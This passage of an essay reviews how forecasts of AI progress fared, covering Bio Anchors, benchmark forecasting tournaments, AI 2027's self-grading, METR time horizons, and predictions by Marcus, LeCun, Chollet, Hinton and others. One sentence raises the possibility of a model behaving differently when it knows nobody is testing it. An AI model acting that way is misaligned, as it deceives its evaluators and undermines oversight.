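Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* report, written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, builds a causal model from inputs. The model calculates "effective compute" by multiplying the money companies will spend on training by the computing power a dollar buys, then adjusting for improvements in training methods. Cotra compared this with several estimates of how much AGI might need, based on quantities such as the computation in a human brain, and got a median date around 2050.

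*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective from the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that their efficiency roughly tripled each year, a gain of about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

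According to the retrospective, the model has to cover about 12 factors of ten in computing power. In a simplified calculation where effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, this takes 12/log₁₀ *g* years.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only the efficiency of training methods corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
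| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the original assumptions give a date of about 2042, and the corrected ones give about 2032. These dates are rough because the real model uses a range of targets, and its growth rates change over time. A later version by Tom Davidson also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into that version, its forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030.

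Each input in this model is itself a trend. Cotra extended curves for spending, prices and efficiency, and used a causal account to decide how to combine them. This structure let Crox find out which assumption had failed. When a forecast based on a single curve of AI performance is wrong, the forecaster doesn't learn why. However, a model with many inputs can go wrong in many places, and its complexity can hide that the answer depends mostly on one or two guesses.

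If Cotra's estimate of the necessary computing power were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only about five years at the original growth rate and three at the corrected one. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's deeper objection that a new method could make that estimate irrelevant. He expected such methods to arrive before 2050 if the existing ones didn't reach AGI first. According to the retrospective, no change that large had happened by 2026, though he deserves credit for expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did.

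Forecasters have no trend to extend for some causes of AI progress, such as the discovery of a better learning algorithm. Erdil estimated the chance that researchers will find one as good as the brain's by 2030. He assumed the search would take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, based on how much useful computation could have happened during evolution. If researchers have used 10³⁰ so far and reach 10³³ by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 factors of ten. If each factor is equally likely to contain the answer, the chance is 20%, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the chance of human-level AI by then is higher, because more computing power can make up for a worse algorithm.

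The assumptions behind this calculation are harder to check than the arithmetic. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ raises the 20% to 30%. Yudkowsky rejects a similar figure for evolution as a guide to when AGI will arrive. Erdil uses his figure only as an upper limit, which is easier to defend, but his answer still depends on how he distributes the probability below it.

Newer forecasts combine METR's time horizon with a causal claim about what happens once it gets long enough. According to the retrospective, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, guessed that AI could begin seriously improving itself when the horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. If the horizon starts at the 12 hours METR measured in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it reaches three working weeks (120 hours) in about April 2027 and three working months (500 hours) in about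 January 2028. Uncertainty about the threshold alone therefore moves the date by nine months. The threshold might also correspond to a very different number on METR's graph, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research.

In a forecast like this, the trend supplies the date, and the causal claim gives a reason to stop trusting the trend after that date. In an extreme case that Christiano described and considered coherent but unlikely, AI output doubles every year until AI takes over AI research, after which doublings take six months, three months and so on. The first three of these faster doublings take ten and a half months and multiply output by eight. The old trend would have multiplied it by 1.8 in that time.

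### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides use trends and causal reasoning, so much of their disagreement is about whether the process behind AI progress is stable. Christiano sees a growing industry in which many small advances add up, while Yudkowsky sees a search that could come across a powerful new method at any time. Knowing about chips and budgets helps with this question because it can show that an input is about to run out or grow faster, but it helps much less in predicting a discovery.

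They also disagree about what a causal account has to predict. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed past events as support without saying beforehand what he expected. They tried to find a bet on Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano suggested that its revenue might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if it had stagnated for five years or taken a massive leap within two, and they didn't settle on a bet. It's reasonable to think that the future is hard to predict, but someone who thinks so can't claim much credit when a surprise comes.

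Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress is also hard to test, because nobody knows which measure of progress to plot. In a later exchange, he and Christiano discussed a report that the program EfficientZero could learn Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this, if true, contradicted Christiano's view. But he had trouble finding out how many frames an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, and without that number nobody could say how large the improvement was.

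Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once the question is specific. Circuits are of little use for predicting how long a task the best model will be able to complete in a year's time, and the main choice there is between extending METR's curve and modeling the inputs. But a finding about a particular model's internal states could settle whether it will behave differently when it knows nobody is testing it, a question to which the industry's growth rate is irrelevant.

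## How numerical forecasts of AI progress turned out

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts on four AI benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became standard tests of language models. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The forecasters expected the best scores by June 30, 2022 to be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. According to a 2023 review on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, the forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

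A trend model would not have helped with MATH, because the only earlier record was 6.9%, from early 2021. A rule that always predicts no change would have missed by more than the forecasters did. MMLU had a few earlier results, but different pairs of them give very different forecasts. A line from GPT-2 (32.4%, February 2019) to a model called UnifiedQA (48.9%, October 2020) reaches about 66% by June 2022. A line from GPT-3 (43.9%, July 2020) to UnifiedQA reaches 90% by the same date. Both are higher than the forecasters' 57%, but we know only in hindsight that the first was closer.

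The MATH result also depended on the deadline. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Even so, later scores show that they were badly wrong about the pace. The table includes forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many people.

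| Date | Commissioned forecast, 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | 94.8%, reached by January 2025 |

The last score comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question that closed on January 1, 2025 with a community median of 95%. That near-perfect forecast doesn't show foresight, because by then people could look up almost all the scores.

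### What Steinhardt changed

In 2021 Steinhardt had thought the commissioned MATH forecasts too optimistic, so he would have done even worse. The following July he published his own forecasts for June 2023, in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). They came from a one-hour exercise with his research group, which approached the MATH score in several ways:

1. The group extended the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month, which would take it to 85.1%. Scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, giving 71%.
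2. They listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its candidate answers, and estimated what each might add. The middle estimate was a gain of 21 points, which also gives 71%.
3. They allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress.
4. Steinhardt adjusted upward because he had underestimated progress before, and moved closer to the Metaculus median.

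His final median forecast was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. For comparison, the table includes a straight-line projection based on his estimate that MMLU scores had been rising by 1.2 points a month.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19 |
| Straight line from the latest record | 85.1% | 81.9% | 10 |
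| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% | 10 |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% | 4 |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | – |

Steinhardt did clearly better than the straight line and the Hypermind forecasters. But we can't credit this to his knowledge of how Minerva worked, because the slowed-down trend and the list of improvements gave the same 71%. When he checked the list a year later, most of the improvements had contributed, but he had forgotten that bigger models also train on more data. The improvement he had ranked first, choosing better among candidate answers, added about 10 points in the record-setting study, but the contest rules excluded the result that used it.

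Knowledge of particular models helped more visibly in forecasting MMLU scores. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics questions. Steinhardt calculated that combining their strengths would already give 74.2%, which was higher than Hypermind's median forecast for the following year. A trend line through the official records would not have reflected the combined score either, since no single model had yet achieved it.

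Two results are a very small sample, and these two were closely related. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 set the MATH record. A forecaster who expected a model as strong as GPT-4 would have done well on both.

### Experts, superforecasters and two simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had more participants and many more questions. Its 169 forecasters included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the scores that AI models reached on three benchmarks, the last of which tests understanding of long texts:

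| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This reflects worse on the forecasters if the three benchmarks move independently than if they move together. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 2.3% chance of all three occurring, and the superforecasters' about 0.13%. But one good model can raise all three scores. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the experts' chance would be 21.4% and the superforecasters' 7.2%. The actual correlation is probably between these extremes, so the experts' record on these questions is disappointing, but not bad enough to discredit them.

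The experts may have done better partly because they knew the latest scores. In the first round, superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their MATH forecast for 2024 at 55%, apparently because they had not taken Minerva's score of 50% into account. A trend model with current data would have had the same advantage as the experts.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off in the examples the institute gives. For instance, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have expected technology of every kind to advance faster, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

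In a comparison close to Meehl's, the institute also scored two simple algorithms in the tournament, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

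This is the best evidence here for preferring a simple rule to one person's judgment. But the comparison pools all 38 questions, including ones on nuclear weapons and energy. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. On MATH, a no-change rule would have failed completely.

### The survey on 2025

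In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The last column of the table shows the rise the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% would be a perfect forecast. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024.

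| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
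| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The medians beat a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. They were very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck, because o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% while people were still answering. The median before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median afterward was about 10% too high.

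On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch's reviewer suspected two mistakes, based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave. Some forecasters relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Both groups used knowledge about the particular case, which made their forecasts worse.

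But arguments from past patterns also failed. Some forecasters expected a very high score on SWE-bench Verified because benchmark scores often climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Others pointed out that companies were working hard to improve their scores on it. Both points were right, but the score still fell short of the median forecast.

Plain extrapolation would have done badly on revenue, which grew about 4.8 times. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning assumed it would double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, because the OpenAI part came from August 2024, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion, far below the result.

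On public concern, the no-change rule was much more accurate than the median forecast. About 0.45% of Americans had previously named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

The forecasters also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

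Fewer than half of the forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue. The benchmark ranges look well calibrated, but hundreds of people forecast the same five scores, so there are only five outcomes to check.

The survey can't show whether people who extended trends did better than people who reasoned about causes, because most forecasters gave no explanation and the explanations given were often unclear. Of the 33 explanations of revenue forecasts, 22 were too vague to show whether the forecaster had understood that the question was about annualized revenue. Some of these forecasters said they were extending previous trends but didn't say which ones.

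### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI progress through 2027 and includes many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment that the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

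The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what models can do. This choice is reasonable, but it lowers the grade considerably.

The largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than forecast, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. That forecast was still closer than the $16.5 billion obtained by tripling the company's revenue of about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024.

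The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast one uses. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. One of the graders explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that another low grade, for how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from a lower estimate of the starting point. He added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and that OpenAI's valuation, which had been behind, was about on track.

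Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, so it is fair to say that the central forecast was too fast for 2025. But the scenario describes a single path with no range around it, so the grade can't show whether its authors were overconfident.

Some individual forecasts were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records that one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. No such model solved any of these famous unsolved mathematics problems that year.

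Forecasters had also underestimated benchmark scores in an earlier contest, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions from it and found that forecasters had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Over all the questions there was no sign of bias. Prieto doubted that some of the measures were very informative about AI. One of the computing measures, for example, covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

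Planned Obsolescence reports a similar split in the results of a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI. The clearest underestimates concern language models on tests with definite answers.

Forecasts of more distant events have also moved later. Metaculus forecasters pushed back their date for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a short list of tests. The AI Futures Project's estimates also moved later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update (2026)* moved them slightly earlier again. These are changes of opinion about events that haven't happened, so they can't be scored as misses.

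### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

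The test had only 15 problems, so reaching a 2030 forecast within weeks is a less dramatic failure than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because the question asks for the highest score achieved.

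Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have had more mixed results so far. In January she chose five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, including playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel, and arguably one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper.

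Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes alone doesn't establish that. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, or three by mid-August if they arrive at an even rate, and there had been two clear successes and two doubtful ones. She also warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Her forecast of the 50% time horizon was a clearer miss, since it already looked too low by early March.

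Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel that began on April 20, when the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The table compares participants' forecasts of that horizon for the end of the year with extrapolations from METR's three doubling times.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
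| Median member of the public | 3 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 197 days) | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023 (131 days) | 5.8 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (89 days) | 10.9 hours |

The median expert's forecast implies a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than in any of METR's trends. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That horizon exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

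METR's doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so this calculation assumes both horizons grow at the same rate. A single new model also can't show which trend is right. But the experts expected growth to slow from the start, and the first measurement after the survey began showed no slowdown.

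## How predictions argued from the workings of AI systems turned out

Participants in the surveys and tournaments had to give a number and a date, so anyone could score their answers later. In many famous predictions about AI since 2012, the forecaster instead explains how a type of system learns, then concludes that it will never do a certain task or will soon do it better than people. These forecasters mostly argued from general theories of learning and had not traced the computations inside a particular network, so their record can't show how useful mechanistic interpretability is for forecasting.

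### Computers that need a programmer's rules

In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over. They expected computers to compete well with people "when a problem can be specified", meaning that success is measurable and easy to check. They reasoned that a programmer has to write rules for what the computer should do in every contingency.

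That reason turned out to be wrong. Language models answer questions and write programs, though nobody wrote rules for these tasks or fully understands how the models do them. But Erdil points out that clear specifications may still matter for a different reason. Developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is easier when a program can check the answer.

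Erdil also criticizes the economists who later described AI systems as "prediction machines" and said the systems' main effect would be to make prediction cheap. He thinks generative AI overturned this view. However, a chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, so the economists could claim to have been right. Their description is too vague to score because it fits both a program that labels photographs and one that writes software.

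Erdil attributes both mistakes to extrapolating from what AI could already do. Frey and Osborne did describe a mechanism, but only that of the software they knew. Applying an account of how today's systems work to systems that don't exist yet is also extrapolation.

### Marcus and the wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known prediction of a limit in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had dominated AI for a decade. The text is more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and that larger models were beginning to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

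Marcus argued that deep-learning networks are good at filling in between examples they have seen but often do badly on anything new. A program that manipulates symbols can apply a rule to any input, so given *x* = *y* + 2, it can find *x* for every *y*. His evidence included a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time so that players can't memorize it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus wanted hybrids of the two methods.

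Marcus's prediction did badly as a short-term forecast about reasoning. Minerva made its big jump on the MATH benchmark less than four months later, and by early 2025 the best models had nearly mastered the test. Marcus could reply that he meant scaling had failed to improve "genuine comprehension", but he didn't specify a score that would demonstrate it, so nobody can check that part of the prediction.

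Marcus later told *Communications of the ACM* that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. The essay supports that reading, and the claim still stands, but the claim has no deadline and is compatible with many more years of rapid progress. He had already written in an earlier paper, *Deep Learning*, that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012.

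Developers have since given language models tools, such as a way to write and run programs, and trained them to reason in steps. Marcus thinks some of these systems "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", the hybrid approach he recommends, according to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*. He has a point when a model gets its arithmetic right by running a program, because the network alone might have failed. But a limit on one method doesn't reliably predict what AI will do when developers can add another method.

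Marcus has also tried to make his disagreements testable. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, set out a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

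On those sums alone, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. Soon after they made the bet, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Six of the ten tasks need only the abilities of ordinary adults or experts, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. For Brundage to win, an AI that did all six would still have to do two of the other four, which are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

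Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. This prediction is harder to score because the judges will rule only on what AI systems can do at the end of 2027, and people can easily disagree about what counts as following a film.

### What text can't teach

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained his doubts on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*, 2022). He argued that teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know how the physical world works. A system that lacked this knowledge and learned only by trial and error, he said, would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to.

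LeCun thought even the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He thought machines might acquire this background knowledge by watching videos and predicting what happens next. A network predicting text can score every word in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, but a video can continue in infinitely many ways, and LeCun said nobody knew how to represent them properly.

LeCun's best-known example from 2022 was an object sitting on a table. When someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it. Language models have since answered the question correctly, so he was wrong to think it was beyond them, although the test lost some of its value once people had discussed it in print, and many later models were also trained on images.

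LeCun's physical tests are harder for an AI system to pass just by learning from text descriptions of the task. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann Lecun* (2024), he said that AI systems couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours, or clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. He set no deadline, so a capable robot could prove him wrong, but his prediction could never be confirmed.

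His present view has not been refuted. He says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest language model has from its training, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. That claim doesn't rule out reaching human-level intelligence with a language model improved in other ways. In *EP20* (2025), however, he also rejects synthetic data, human coaching after the initial training, and new kinds of reinforcement learning as routes to superintelligence. This broader claim is easier to refute because it allows fewer exceptions.

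### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, another AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well the system handles something new. He built a test, ARC, around this theory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet later argued that large language models mostly reuse memorized patterns, and that scaling alone wouldn't solve such puzzles.

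For several years Chollet was right. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020, and the much stronger GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. This contradicts the impression that the puzzles would remain difficult for AI for long, but not Chollet's claim about scaling alone, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026.

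ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

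Chollet's theory helped him design tests that exposed a weakness, but it was little help in predicting how fast developers would overcome that weakness. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that a model's performance depends partly on the software around it, which makes it hard to say what the model can do alone.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Mechanistic arguments can also make people too optimistic about AI. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, said at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", according to Data Skeptic. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He reasoned that a network can learn from far more scans than any doctor will ever see.

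The five-year period ended in 2021 and the ten-year period in November 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the forecast from the advice, which was clearly bad. In 2025, according to Gans, American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015.

These figures don't show whether AI reads scans better than doctors, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Most of the models available in 2025 looked for a single condition in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a modest part of a radiologist's work. Networks can learn from millions of scans, but many conditions don't have that many reliably labeled examples. These limits are strong evidence that Hinton's five-year forecast failed even for image reading.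 A proper test of the ten-year version would compare AI with radiologists on all the scans that arrive at ordinary hospitals.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he says he was off by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into 15 and move the date to 2031.

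Gans and his co-authors did better in their book *Prediction Machines* because they looked at the work radiologists do. They expected people to keep five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including overruling the machine when they have information it lacks. Hinton understood neural networks far better than they did, but forecasting what would happen to radiologists also required knowledge of hospitals.

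### Scaling and the models that "just want to learn"

Two other researchers predicted that larger networks would succeed, and were much closer to the truth. In a 2014 talk, Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that because neurons fire slowly, the brain can perform only about ten sequential steps in a tenth of a second. A ten-layer network should therefore be able to do whatever the brain does in that time, if training can find the right weights. He concluded that with enough data and a big enough network, "success is guaranteed". Marcus quotes a similar rule from Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task a typical person does in under a second, either then or in the near future.

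Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, came to his view partly from experiments on speech recognition, in which larger networks and more data kept improving the results. He has recalled Sutskever telling him that the models "just want to learn". In 2020 he co-wrote the OpenAI paper that expressed this pattern of improvement as scaling laws. Their case combined a reason to think that large networks could learn almost anything with a measured trend in how quickly they improved.

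Marcus objected in Nautilus that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, unlike the law of gravity. He also quoted a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that computers able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years away. Chatbots now do the last two, though not always reliably. Nobody can score the claim about thinking without first agreeing on what would count as thinking.

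Sutskever's guarantee is also impossible to score strictly, since he could blame any failure on too little data or too small a network. The practical advice to keep making models bigger deserves credit, because it worked better than most researchers expected. But developers also changed how they trained the models, above all by adding reinforcement learning. The record therefore supports the view that scaling was a very good bet, but it doesn't show that scaling the original method would have been enough.

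### A gold medal by 2025

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did settle on one forecast that would test their disagreement. In November 2021 they discussed whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). In at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold under the usual time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

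Christiano had raised his estimate after studying past problems and medal thresholds. He thought conventional programs could solve most geometry problems and some kinds of algebra by brute force. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, so an AI might succeed in a year when the problems suited it. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance by position and subject.

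In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal-level score on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Some people were unsure whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year, and Christiano clarified in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the contest. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

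Yudkowsky won, but both had thought an AI gold medal unlikely, with Yudkowsky giving it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored a better 0.25. Christiano proposed measuring the win in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Yudkowsky gained one bit by this measure because his probability was twice Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

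Christiano knew the problems, but that didn't help him foresee how AI would win. He and several commenters had considered which problems a specialized solver could handle, but the winner was a general language model, as OpenAI stressed in a statement that Redwood Research reproduces. One commenter had put the chance at 30% and, when someone asked why, offered little more than an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. One result isn't enough to conclude that this intuition was better than analysis.

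The result is also weak evidence about their wider dispute over trends. Christiano wrote beforehand that there was almost no trend in olympiad scores to extrapolate and that little money had gone into theorem proving, so he was mostly testing his intuition about an unfamiliar field. He still planned to change his views if he lost, perhaps by raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

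The medal is also awkward for Marcus's 2022 argument that deep learning would probably need help from symbolic methods to reason through complex problems, because the language model used no symbolic tools. He could reply that a written proof is itself a string of symbols and that the model had learned to manipulate them by rules, but it did so without a separate symbolic program.

### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

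Marcus's prediction of a wall and Hinton's about radiologists are famous partly because they failed, so they are poor evidence that people who reason from mechanisms usually get AI wrong. Suppose people make 1,000 such predictions and 700 come true. If 10% of the failures become famous but only 1% of the successes do, there will be 30 famous failures and seven famous successes. The failure rate would then be 81% among the famous predictions, compared with 30% among all 1,000.

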